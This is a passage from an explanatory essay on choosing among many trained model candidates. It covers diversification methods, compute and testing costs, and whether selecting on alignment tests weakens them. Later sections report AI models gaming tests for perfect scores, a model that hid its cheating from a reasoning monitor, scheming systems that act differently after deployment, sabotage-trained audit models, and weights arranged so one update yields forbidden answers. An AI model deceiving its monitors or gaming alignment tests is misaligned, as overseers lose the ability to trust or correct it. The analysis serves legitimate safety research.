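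Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of birds. In training, every waterbird appeared in front of water and every land bird in front of land. They measured worst-group accuracy, which here depends on birds in front of the wrong background. Choosing the better of two independently trained models gave 36.0%, while choosing the better of two DivDis heads gave 82.4%. The selection step was the same, so the 46-point difference came from having a better candidate to choose.

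DivDis is not always the best option. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0% with or without group labels for tuning. Three other methods reached between 64% and 81% when tuned with group labels, but only between 24% and 41% without them.

Pagliardini and colleagues' method, D-BAT, trains the models one at a time. The first model learns in the ordinary way. The second also learns to predict the training labels, but it pays a penalty for agreeing with the first model on unlabelled images. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to "yes", the penalty for an image is

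$$-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)\,p_2\big)$$

The penalty is 1.7 when both models are 90% sure of "yes", and 0.2 when the second is instead 90% sure of "no".

Suppose every training image shows either a red circle or a blue square, and the first model has learned colour. If the unlabelled images include red squares and blue circles, the second model must follow shape to disagree with the first on them. Pagliardini and colleagues prove a formal version of this. On the coloured digits, D-BAT reached 90.2% accuracy. In a version with only the digits 0 to 4, it reached 90.1%, compared with 27.1% for ordinary training, even though the unlabelled images showed only the digits 5 to 9.

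The results on natural images were mixed. On Camelyon17, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 93.1% with unlabelled images from the test hospital, and to 88.8% with images from other hospitals. On Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects, it rose only from 50.4% to 51.1%, which is within the noise.

D-BAT can also fail if the second model learns to disagree with the first without learning a different feature. For example, if the unlabelled images are slightly blurrier than the training images, the second model could classify sharp images by colour and reverse that answer on blurry ones. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not promote varied features when the two sets of images are so easy to tell apart.

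### When disagreement leads to a sensible model

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that how well DivDis and D-BAT work depends heavily on the mix of unlabelled images. Let r be the share of those images for which the shortcut, such as colour, gives the right answer. On a yes-or-no task, a model that disagrees with the shortcut on every image is right on a share 1 − r of them. D-BAT trains a model to disagree in this way, so it works best when r is zero and the shortcut is always wrong. DivDis trains a model to agree with the shortcut half the time, so it works best when r is one half.

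Accuracy fell by up to 30 points away from these values, and adjusting the strength of the penalty did not make up for the loss. A developer can't calculate r from unlabelled images but could estimate it to within about 10 points by labelling 100 random ones, which may be worth doing before choosing a method.

The type of network mattered about as much. Benoit and colleagues compared many combinations of architecture and pretraining, and the second-best combination was 10 to 20 points less accurate than the best. The best combination also differed between datasets, and accuracy on ImageNet did not reliably predict which it would be. They could make D-BAT succeed with one architecture and perform near chance with another, or the reverse, by changing only the unlabelled images.

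Training more models did not help D-BAT or DivDis on the bird photographs. The best D-BAT model was 57.1% accurate on the worst group with either two models or five, and DivDis got worse with as many as 64 heads. The researchers did not test Teney and colleagues' method, which needed at least four models for the collages because there were four separate features to find.

Benoit and colleagues also prove that disagreement alone doesn't guarantee that any model beats chance. Two images with yes-or-no labels have four possible sets of answers: (yes, yes), (yes, no), (no, yes) and (no, no). Any two of these sets agree on at most half the images, so all four count as diverse. If (yes, yes) is correct, a method could return the other three, none of which is more than 50% accurate. With n images, up to 2n − 1 models can differ this much without any of them doing better than 50%.

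The good results therefore depend on which features neural networks learn easily. When a penalty rules out colour, the next easiest feature is often shape, which people would also use. If the next easiest is the camera's date stamp, the developer will get a model that relies on date stamps. Testing cannot fix this because, as Benoit and colleagues point out, selection cannot make up for the lack of a good candidate.

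### Merging candidates instead of choosing one

Developers can also combine the candidates into a single model. *Model soups* (2022) describes averaging the corresponding weights of several fine-tuned models, and reports that the merged model is often better than the original with the best validation score. Unlike averaging the predictions of 50 models, this takes no extra computing power when deployed, because only one model has to run.

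Merging has an advantage over selection when the candidates are about equally good but make different mistakes, because averaging can cancel some of the errors specific to each model. Jordan's CIFAR-10 models were like this. When one candidate has learned a much better strategy than the rest, merging is likely to dilute it, as averaging did in the two-weight example.

The candidates also have to be similar enough for averaging their weights to work. Two networks can perform the same calculation with their internal units in a different order, and averaging their weights would then mix unrelated units. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model mostly avoid this problem, unlike separately pretrained models. But even fine-tuned copies can be too far apart. For example, if two BERT models come from the separate basins that Juneja and colleagues found, their average could be worse than either model.

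A developer can combine the two approaches by merging only the candidates that do well on the stress tests. The merged model's score may be far from the average of the original models' scores, so the developer has to stress-test it too before deploying it.

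## What choosing among many candidates costs

Getting more varied candidates usually takes more training runs, and every extra model has to go through the stress tests. The fifth premise is that the improvement is worth this expense. The improvement often is worth it for image classifiers and lending models, but developers of the largest language models can realistically repeat only the later stages of training.

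### The bill and the gain

Let S be the cost of any training that the candidates share, T the cost of training each one separately from there, and E the cost of testing one. The total for N candidates is

$$C(N) = S + N\,T + N\,E$$

The cost rises linearly with the number of candidates, but each extra candidate adds less to the gain. With a noiseless test, the best of N candidates should lead the average one by c(N) true spreads, which is 1.54 for ten candidates and 2.25 for fifty. Going from ten to fifty therefore adds only 0.71, less than half the gain from the first ten. The second candidate adds 0.56, the eleventh about 0.05, and the fifty-first less than 0.01.

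How much these fractions matter depends on the true spread. With the spreads reported earlier, choosing the best of ten ImageNet classifiers would gain 0.4 points on drawings but 3.7 on pixelated images. A developer should therefore train a few candidates and estimate the spread before deciding whether to train more.

### Branching late

Suppose pretraining a model costs 100 units and the later training for its intended use costs 10. Ten full runs cost 1,100 units, while ten branches from one pretrained model cost 200. The table leaves out the cost of testing, and its second column assumes that branches vary as much as full runs.

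| Candidates | Expected lead (true spreads) | Cost of full runs | Cost of branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 220 | 120 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 550 | 150 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1,100 | 200 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 5,500 | 600 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 11,000 | 1,100 |

In practice, branches vary less because they share whatever pretraining fixed. In the BERT-large experiment, their spread was about 90% of the full spread on HANS and two-thirds of it on misspelled sentences.

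Even so, branches are the better use of 1,100 units. A developer can have either ten full runs, with an expected lead of 1.54 spreads, or 100 branches, with an expected lead of about 2.3 on HANS and 1.7 on misspelled sentences. Full runs would give the larger lead only if pretraining accounted for more than about 62% of the variance. That could happen if the pretrained model lacks some feature altogether, since branching is unlikely to supply it.

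Branching saves less as later training uses more compute relative to pretraining. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, assumed in its estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending that the extra training behind the company's first reasoning models used between 1% and 30% as much compute as their base models. At 30%, ten branches use 400 units and ten full runs use 1,300. If later training used as much compute as pretraining, the figures would be 1,100 and 2,000, so branching would save less than half.

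Training several candidates takes very little compute when the models are small. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports fine-tuning language models with five seeds per task on two GPUs, despite "limited computational resources."

### Dropping candidates early

Successive halving saves money by stopping most candidates' training early. The developer trains many candidates a little, tests them cheaply, drops the worse half and continues with the rest. Suppose 16 branches start from one pretrained model and the later training costs 10 units per branch, as before.

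| Round | Candidates | Share of later training completed | Cost of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1/8 | 20 |
| 2 | 8 | 1/4 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/2 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | all | 10 |

After the fourth round, the developer deploys the better of the two finalists. The later training has used 50 units, compared with 160 for finishing all 16 candidates. The same 50 units would have been enough to finish five candidates.

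Finishing five candidates gives an expected lead of 1.16 spreads. Whether halving beats that depends on how well early stress-test scores predict final ones. If they predict them perfectly, the developer gets the best of 16, with an expected lead of 1.77 spreads. If early scores are unrelated to final ones, the first three cuts are random and the developer gets the best of two, with an expected lead of 0.56.

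A simpler scheme shows roughly how well early scores must predict final ones. The developer trains all 16 candidates an eighth of the way and finishes only the leader, which takes slightly less compute than fully training three. The expected lead is 1.77 times the correlation between early and final scores, compared with 0.85 for the best of three fully trained candidates. The scheme is therefore better only if the correlation is above about 0.48.

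Early results may not be a reliable basis for dropping candidates partway through training. *PolyPythias* compares small language models' multiple-choice answers during training with their final answers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. About 7% of the way through pretraining, agreement was around 0.5. Finished models trained with different seeds also agreed with each other at around 0.5, so a run's early answers predicted its final answers about as well as another run's final answers did. The study compared individual answers on ordinary tests, not rankings on stress tests. Agreement rose steadily after that point, so dropping candidates later would be safer.

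Early differences can also disappear, as they mostly did when Jordan trained his CIFAR-10 models for longer. A developer who cuts candidates early might choose a model for a lead that further training would erase.

Cutting candidates early works better for removing broken runs. Of the 50 runs in *PolyPythias*, only two had outlying final accuracy, and both had shown sudden spikes in training error. But ordinary validation would usually catch such runs too.

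Halving also requires more tests, 30 across the four rounds compared with five for the five finished candidates. If each test uses 2 units, halving uses 110 units in total, enough to train and test nine candidates fully, for an expected lead of 1.49. The developer therefore has to use small tests in the early rounds, which are noisier and make the cuts less reliable.

### Screening without labels

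An even cheaper screen would need no labelled test data. Arpit (2026), in *TPV*, proposes one based on test prediction variance, which measures how much a model's outputs change when its weights change slightly:

$$\mathrm{TPV} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\delta w}\big[\lVert f_{w+\delta w}(x) - f_w(x)\rVert^2\big]$$

Here w is the trained weights and δw is a small random change to them. The formula contains no labels. Arpit proves that for very wide networks, its value on training inputs approaches its value on test inputs from the same distribution. In simulations, the two values also stayed close for narrow networks trained on 1,000 examples, but not for networks trained on ten.

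Models with lower variance often performed better. Arpit fine-tuned four image networks on pet photographs with 10% of the labels deliberately wrong, using five combinations of settings for each network. Within each network, the combinations with lower variance tended to have higher validation accuracy. The relationship was weaker across networks. In other experiments, it reversed when models had not fitted their training data well, since a model that ignores its input also has very stable predictions.

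The screen is much less promising for near-equivalent candidates. Arpit found a noisier relationship among models with similar losses and left shifts in the inputs to future work. In the two-weight model from the beginning, the prediction is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so a small change to the weights alters it by δw₁x₁ + δw₂x₂, whatever the weights were. The candidates (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8) therefore have the same variance, though one does far worse when x₂ drops to zero. The screen might help a developer discard poorly trained models before paying for labels, but it can't replace the stress test.

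### Using models that already exist

Most developers train many models anyway while looking for good settings. If 20 of them fall within the tolerance on ordinary validation, T is zero and the developer pays only for testing. The developer should run the stress tests only after tuning, so their scores don't influence the search.

Researchers often put their whole budget into tuning settings. *SPICE* (2026), a paper on distributed pretraining with models of up to 551 million weights, reports results from one seed per configuration because tuning took priority over repeated runs.

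Large developers also train far more than they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3% over slightly later periods. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Few of the unreleased models are likely to be near-equivalent to the final one, so these figures don't mean that OpenAI has spare candidates to choose from.

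Checkpoints from the final run also require no extra training, and they may differ about as much as seeds do on broad averages. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores across several tasks of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a model with 3 billion weights, and a standard deviation of 0.5 between checkpoints. On a grammar test, the three seeds differed by up to 1.6 points. The main experiments at this size had already used about 1.07 trillion tokens (pieces of text), so the researchers repeated only the configuration that mattered most to their conclusions.

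### Who can afford full runs

Training a ResNet-50 probably costs less than $100 on rented hardware, and training a random forest for a lender costs almost nothing, so fifty full runs are practical for both.

Training many small language models is also affordable. The 45 new runs in *PolyPythias* took about 10²² arithmetic operations in total, counting the usual six per weight per token. If the chips run at 25% of their peak speed and cost $2 an hour, both within the ranges that Denain and Wu use, that comes to about $25,000. The true cost was probably higher, since small models use the chips less efficiently. Limited compute still kept the project to models of 410 million weights or fewer. *PolyPythias* also mentions an earlier set of ten models with 7 billion weights, each trained on 210 billion tokens. On the same assumptions, that set would cost about $200,000.

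Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $490 million, though the estimates are very uncertain because xAI's public statements are vague. The training run is the largest Epoch AI knows of. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, over 5,000 times as much compute as those ten models together.

Ten such runs would cost $4.9 billion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent an estimated $5.9 billion or more on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. The ten runs would have taken over 80% of that $5.9 billion. Doing every final run ten times would have raised OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute spending by about 86% and tripled MiniMax's.

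A developer that always trains the largest model it can afford will never have the money to train ten of them, even if its budget grows quickly. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that spending is growing fourfold a year. But the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Cheaper chips make up some of the difference.

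A developer could afford to repeat the full training of a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) calculates that a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, and OpenAI had an estimated 1.7 million at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. At $30 million each, ten full runs would cost $300 million, or about 7% of the $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on training models in 2025. That would be hard to justify when late branches would probably give most of the same variety for much less. For the very largest models, late branches are the only realistic option, and a developer may manage only a few if the later training is long.

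### When testing costs more than training

An expert has to label a photograph only once, however many models the developer tests, but someone has to grade each model's free-form answers separately.

If an expert takes six minutes per item and charges $100 an hour, each item costs $10. Measuring 50 candidates to within 2 points takes about 9,500 items by the Hoeffding bound. Labelling 9,500 photographs once for all 50 candidates costs $95,000, while grading 9,500 answers from each candidate costs $4.75 million. The grading cost of $95,000 per candidate is small compared with a $490 million training run, but it would far exceed the cost of fine-tuning a model on two GPUs.

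Agentic tests, in which a model carries out long tasks with tools, may not need an expert if a program can check the result. But each candidate has to do all the tasks, often several times because its behaviour varies between attempts. If each attempt costs $20, running 500 tasks three times each would cost $30,000 per candidate.

A developer can reduce these bills by running all 50 candidates through a cheap automatic test and sending only the best five to the experts, which lowers the grading cost in the example to $475,000. As with successive halving, the saving is worthwhile only if the cheap test ranks the candidates in a similar order to the expensive one.

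### What else the money could buy

Critics can object that the same compute would be better used to train a larger model. The ImageNet experiments strongly support this objection, since the average BiT model correctly classified more than twice as many pixelated images as the best of 50 ResNet-50 models would.

But Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025) argue in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* that performance on many tasks levels off as models grow. They cite one study that found no difference between logistic regression and deep learning in predicting seizures in epilepsy patients. In such cases, the alternatives to spending resources on selection are collecting more data and improving the tests, not training a larger model.

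Varoquaux and colleagues also report that models of similar size differ as much in performance as models of different sizes. Those models differ in design and training as well as seed, so the finding supports improving the pipeline more than running it 50 times and selecting among the results.

A larger model also costs more every time someone uses it, whereas selection adds nothing to the cost of an answer. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, so a model that was 10% more expensive to run would have added roughly $240 million in six months. But Anthropic says customers want more than its compute can supply, so any chips it used to train extra candidates could have served paying customers instead.

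Money is often better spent on more test items than on more candidates. Suppose a developer has ten candidates with a true spread of 1 point and a test with noise of 2 points. The winner's expected true lead over the average candidate is then 0.69 points. Forty more candidates would raise it to 1.01, while four times as many test items would raise it to 1.09 and make the winner's score much less inflated. If the noise is 1 point, the extra candidates help more, raising the lead from 1.09 to 1.59, while the larger test raises it only to 1.38. The developer still has to compare the costs, but the larger test can be used again for the next model, while the rejected candidates will probably never be used.

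## Whether selecting on an alignment test makes the test less informative

The sixth premise is that using a test to choose a model doesn't make the test less informative. A developer who pays for a larger test in order to reuse it on the next model is relying on this. The earlier discussion of reuse dealt with luck on a finite set of items, which fresh items of the same kind can correct. Alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, have a further problem. A chat model can pass an honesty test because it is honest or because it has learned what honest answers look like, and the developer may not be able to find out which by adding more items of the same kind.

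The general problem is Goodhart's law, in Strathern's wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024, *Catastrophic Goodhart*). A developer can target a test by training on it, which changes a model's weights until the model passes, or by selecting on it, which only decides which finished models to keep. In 2025, Matt MacDermott argued that selecting does far less damage than training.

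### Discarding the models that fail

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 essay that surveys both sides, summarises MacDermott's example. A developer has a list of training ideas, and only 10% of attempts produce an aligned model. An alignment test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. If a misaligned model fails, a small change to its weights is enough to make it pass without making it aligned.

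If the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective, training may just make that small change. The finished model would then pass, but the chance that it is aligned would still be about 10%. This is a guess about what gradient descent would do, and the numbers in the example don't prove it.

MacDermott's alternative is to keep the test until training is over, throw away any model that fails, and try another idea. Of 100 attempts, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those pass too. A model that passes is therefore aligned half the time, and the developer needs about 5.6 attempts on average to get one. Given the assumptions, this result is just Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

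$$\frac{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})}\times\frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is 9 in the example. The odds before testing are 1 to 9, so a pass makes them even. The table shows how the result depends on the tests and the share of aligned attempts.

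| Aligned attempts | Tests | Chance that a passing model is aligned | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | One, 90% accurate | 50% | 5.6 |
| 10% | Two, with independent errors | 90% | 11 |
| 10% | Two, but half the misaligned models that fool one also fool the other | 64% | 7.9 |
| 1% | One, with a likelihood ratio of 2 | 2% | 2.2 |
| 1% | Seven of these, with independent errors | 56% | 118 |

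The last two rows assume that 90% of aligned models and 45% of misaligned ones pass each test. One such test is almost useless when aligned models are so rare. Seven could offset that rarity, but getting a model that passes all seven would take about 118 attempts at training a large model, which few developers could pay for, and seven tests with independent errors would be hard to find.

### Attempts that fail together

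The calculation assumes that each attempt is an independent draw, but fifty branches of one pretrained model, trained on the same data with different seeds, may all be aligned or all be misaligned for the same reason. Even quite different training ideas tend to come from the same few researchers and rest on the same beliefs about how models learn.

Suppose it is equally likely that a fifth of attempts are aligned or that none are. The average is still 10%, and a developer who makes one attempt and sees it pass can still be 50% confident that it is aligned. But a developer who retries until an attempt passes will get an aligned model only about 35% of the time. If no attempts are aligned, the developer will still get a mistaken pass after ten attempts on average.

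The number of failures before a pass is therefore evidence about whether the model that passed is aligned. A model that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned. The chance falls to 34% for a model that passes after five failures, and to 19% after ten. If a developer decides in advance to stop after five attempts, a model that passes has a 45% chance of being aligned, but about 41% of the time no model passes. Anyone judging a model by its alignment results should ask how many earlier versions failed.

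### First pass or highest score

A developer with 50 candidates would normally choose the one with the highest score, not the first one that passes. This can work much better, because a score far above the pass mark can be much stronger evidence of alignment than a bare pass. Suppose the scores of aligned and misaligned models follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that the pass mark still classifies 90% of each kind correctly. If each candidate independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the highest scorer of the 50 will be aligned about 94% of the time.

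Picking the highest scorer can also work much worse than taking the first model to pass. Suppose 2% of attempts produce a misaligned model that has learned exactly what the test rewards, and only these models get a perfect score. The first model to pass would be one of them about 10% of the time. The highest scorer would be one of them 64% of the time when picked from 50 models, and 98% of the time when picked from 200.

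Whether testing more candidates helps depends on which models get the very highest scores. A model can hardly score well on pixelated photographs without being good at reading them. A conversation meant to test whether a model would deceive its users is easier to pass for the wrong reason. For that kind of test, the developer might do better to set a minimum standard, use other criteria to choose among the models that meet it, and investigate a perfect score before trusting it.

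### Measuring the pressure

Researchers measure how strongly selection changes a set of outcomes by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the outcomes before and after selection. Its unit here is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms. For the best of N independent draws, the usual formula is

$$D = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula gives 1.4 nats for 10 candidates, 2.9 for 50 and 5.9 for 1,000. It is normally for a chat model that writes N answers and returns the highest-scoring one, but it works equally well for a developer who trains N models.

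*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper limit. It is nearly exact when outcomes are very unlikely to repeat, but can be far too high when there are few possible outcomes. In the paper's example, an answer is equally likely to be good or bad. Selection can at most raise the chance of a good answer from 50% to 100%, a pressure of 0.69 nats, however many answers the developer draws. Similarly, keeping the first model that passes a test applies a pressure of −ln(pass rate). In MacDermott's example, that is −ln(0.18), or 1.7 nats, no matter how many attempts it took.

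The developer can't tell from the number of nats whether selection has improved the model. Requiring an attempt to pass six independent tests, each 90% accurate, also applies about 2.9 nats of selection pressure, and almost every model that passed would be aligned. Taking the best of 50 applies at most the same pressure, but in the example with perfect-scoring misaligned models, it would usually choose one of them.

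The number of candidates limits how unusual the chosen model is likely to be. If one training run in a million produces a misaligned model that passes every test, the chance that 50 candidates include one is at most 1 in 20,000. Training on the tests has no such limit, because each step moves the weights towards whatever passes them.

An experiment by Kwa and colleagues shows how different gradient search and random sampling can be. They used gradients to look for text that would score highly on a reward model, which is a model trained to predict how people would rate an answer. An ordinary chat model would write the best text they found with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰, so no feasible number of random samples would have included it. The text scored 2.2 against an average of 0.3, so the search gained little.

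### When strong selection stops helping

Kwa and colleagues describe an early study in which Gao and colleagues trained chat models against imperfect reward models. Once the models had diverged far enough from the original, their true performance fell as training continued, an effect Gao and colleagues called overoptimization. Beirami and colleagues cite this study among several in which taking the best of N answers gave a better tradeoff between quality and divergence than training did. This gives some support to MacDermott's view, though it concerns selecting answers rather than whole models.

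Kwa and colleagues also work out what happens when selection alone becomes very strong. Write V for a model's true quality, X for the test's error and V + X for the score. If a developer accepts only models that score at least t, the average quality of those models is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid V+X \ge t]$$

Suppose the error X is independent of quality V and has light tails, meaning that errors become rare very quickly as they get larger, as under a bell curve. If quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the accepted models rises without limit as the developer raises the threshold t. A model of ordinary quality would need an implausibly large error to get a very high score, so part of such a score must come from quality.

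If errors in the test score have heavy tails (very large errors are more common than under any exponential distribution) but model quality does not, a huge score is most likely due to a huge error. As the pass mark rises, the average quality of the accepted models eventually falls back to the average for all models, so raising the pass mark from a moderate level can make the chosen models worse.

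Kwa and colleagues found that the reward-model scores they measured mostly appeared to have light tails, but they warn that error and quality are probably not independent. An alignment test scored out of 100 has limited error, but the misaligned models with perfect scores in the earlier example show that a similar problem can occur at the top of a limited scale.

### When training on the test is better

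MacDermott's comparison depends on his assumption that training on the test leaves only 10% of attempts aligned. If training on the test also makes some models more honest, the developer may gain more from the higher share of aligned models than they lose from the weaker test.

Without training on the test, the odds that a passing model is aligned are 9 × 1/9 = 1, or a 50% chance. Suppose training on the test raises the share of aligned models to 50% but reduces the likelihood ratio from 9 to 2. The odds after a pass are then 2 to 1, or 67%. If the share rises only to 20%, the chance after a pass is 33%. If every model passes after training, the test provides no information, and training is the better choice only if it produces aligned models more than half the time.

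A developer who has the budget to train only one model, and will deploy it whatever its test result, gains nothing from an informative test at the end. In the example with a share of 50%, training on the test would make that one model five times as likely to be aligned. A model too weak to work out what a test is for may have to become more honest to pass it, while a stronger one may learn to give the expected answers. A developer could therefore train on the test early and keep different tests for the end.

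All current methods train on some imperfect test of good behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for instance, a model learns to give answers that people or a reward model rate highly. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Neel Nanda's point that developers have to train on some measures, so they must decide which ones. The essay recommends training on some and reserving others whose errors are as different as possible.

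The experiments don't all support the same conclusion. At OpenAI, Baker and colleagues trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The model kept cheating but stopped revealing it in its reasoning. Josh Levy objected that the monitor could see the model's reasoning but not its actions, so hiding its intentions was the easiest way for the model to avoid the penalty.

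In an experiment by FAR, a research organisation, models trained against a lie detector lied more than 85% of the time when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, and less than 25% of the time when it caught more than about 80%. Lying fell similarly when training kept the model close to an honest starting point. These thresholds come from one dataset, but they suggest that training on a test is most dangerous when the test is weak, even though developers who have only a weak test have the most reason to want more from it.

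Nanda was particularly worried about probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. If developers keep refitting them during training, the model might learn to represent dishonesty in a form that no probe could easily find. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this with three open models. After the models were trained against continuously updated probes, new probes fitted from scratch still detected harmfulness with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 and dishonesty with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, close to the values before training. This is good evidence that the information was still there. But the researchers tested the new probes on examples like those used to fit them, so the result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of dishonesty.

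Some procedures that sound like selection are a form of training. In rejection sampling, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the developer trains the model on the chosen answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested this on models that researchers had deliberately given various flaws. Rejection sampling suppressed some of the less stable flaws but systematically increased sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Because rejection sampling changes the weights, MacDermott's argument for discarding finished models doesn't apply to it.

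### Test, find the cause and try again

When a model fails, developers usually try to find out why instead of picking the next idea at random. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay by Sam Bowman, turns this into a strategy for AI systems with roughly the abilities of human experts.

The developer starts from a pretrained model, fine-tunes it to be helpful and honest, and audits it several times during training. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, the developer looks for the cause, perhaps in the training data or a badly designed reward, returns to a point before the problem arose, and changes the training. The developer repeats this until the audits find nothing, and keeps monitoring the model after deployment. If the attempts keep failing in the same way, the developer should change plans and explain why alignment seems difficult.

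The essay concedes that each round applies "a bit of selection pressure" against the audits. It says a developer with a full set of excellent audits could plausibly go through thousands of rounds without doing much damage, but a developer with only two or three audits and bad luck could produce a misaligned model that evades them after a handful of rounds.

Much of this range depends on whether the audits' errors are independent. Suppose every round produces a misaligned model and each of six audits misses 10% of misaligned models. If the errors are independent, one model in a million passes all six, and the chance of getting one within a thousand rounds is about 0.1%. But if 1% of misaligned models pass all six for a shared reason, the chance reaches 50% within 69 rounds. Six ways of questioning a model might share such a blind spot. Combining questions with probes and monitoring makes a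 shared blind spot less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Looking for the cause of a failed audit is meant to make the next model more likely to be aligned, which is its main advantage over blind retrying. But unlike blind retrying, it can lead the developer to make a change that teaches the model to pass the audit without aligning it. Removing the training examples that taught a model to cheat may stop the cheating, while adding the audit's own scenarios with the right answers may teach the model only how to behave in those scenarios. Both changes raise the audit score, so the developer needs a different audit to tell them apart.

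The essay also recommends that a separate team build misaligned models designed to pass every audit. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by training three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company's work and using them in a blind test of its audits. These models were not trained to hide, so catching them would not show that the audits could catch a model that hides.

Automation could make the number of rounds a much bigger problem. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes two runs in which twelve AI agents worked in parallel for seven days, fine-tuning a model to improve its results on an audit of ten kinds of bad behaviour. The researchers added four checks for models that score better without becoming safer. One guards against models that behave well only when they recognise the audit, and another against models that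 refuse more harmless requests. These checks are useful, but they cover only the tricks the researchers thought of in advance.

### Objections to relying on repeated tests

John Wentworth argued in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that trial and error breaks down when developers can't see what went wrong. He compares RLHF to an executive whose pay scheme discourages error messages. Programmers fix some bugs, but the remaining ones become harder to see. The same could happen under the approach in *Putting up Bumpers* if developers repeatedly remove the symptoms their audits detect.

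*Giving AIs safe motivations* argues that developers can't directly and safely test the most important case, which is whether an AI system would decline a real opportunity to escape human control. They have to use a harmless imitation and hope that the result carries over. This is the transfer problem from the fourth premise, with the added difficulty that the real opportunity may be the first case a model has a motive to treat differently.

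*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains how that could happen. It distinguishes AI systems that want the reward itself, systems that want influence later and see good scores as a way to get it, and systems with a mix of habits that happened to score well. All three could behave identically in training and very differently after deployment. The essay is about selection during training, but the same holds when a developer selects among finished models. If an honest model and a scheming one give the same answers on a test, the likelihood ratio is 1, and discarding or retraining models based on that test doesn't favour the honest one.

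Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated what repeated selection might do over many generations. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has a true value and an effect on the alignment score. Models with higher scores are more likely to be copied. A belief counts as deceptive if it raises the score but has negative value. With bell-curve distributions and a correlation ρ between value and score, the share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

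$$\frac14 - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

This is 25% when ρ is zero and about 10% when it is 0.8. Even at 0.8, some deceptive beliefs spread through the whole population in some runs. In another version, Eicher drew 10% of beliefs from a cluster of harmful beliefs that scored as well as good ones. After selection, about 32% of beliefs were deceptive.

That increase partly follows from how the simulation works. Selection removed neutral beliefs, which scored badly, but could not separate the harmful cluster from the good one. Some beliefs from the neutral cluster also counted as deceptive, so the starting share was probably above 10%. In the most complex version, deception fell significantly only when the tests changed over time, the evaluators got better at recognising true value, and new beliefs kept appearing. This supports replacing tests regularly, but the percentages shouldn't be taken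 as estimates for real models, which don't inherit separate beliefs this way.

### What a pass leaves open after an update

Even if selection has not made a test less informative, its result applies only to the model tested. Developers often fine-tune a model again after choosing it, and customers may adapt it further. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no black-box test, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, can guarantee that the model will stay aligned after such an update. This holds for any network that meets some standard mathematical conditions, even if the tester can ask unlimited questions.

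The proof by Bakman and colleagues uses the fact that different weights can compute the same function. Consider a tiny network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. The weight pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both return the input unchanged, so testing outputs cannot distinguish them. Suppose training then pushes the output down, and one step reduces each weight by 0.01 times the other. The first pair becomes (0.99, 0.99), and the output falls by about 2%. The second becomes (9.999, 0), and the output drops to zero. Bakman and colleagues show that someone can arrange a larger network's weights so that one training step on harmless data produces a chosen forbidden answer. The wider the network, the more such answers one step can produce.

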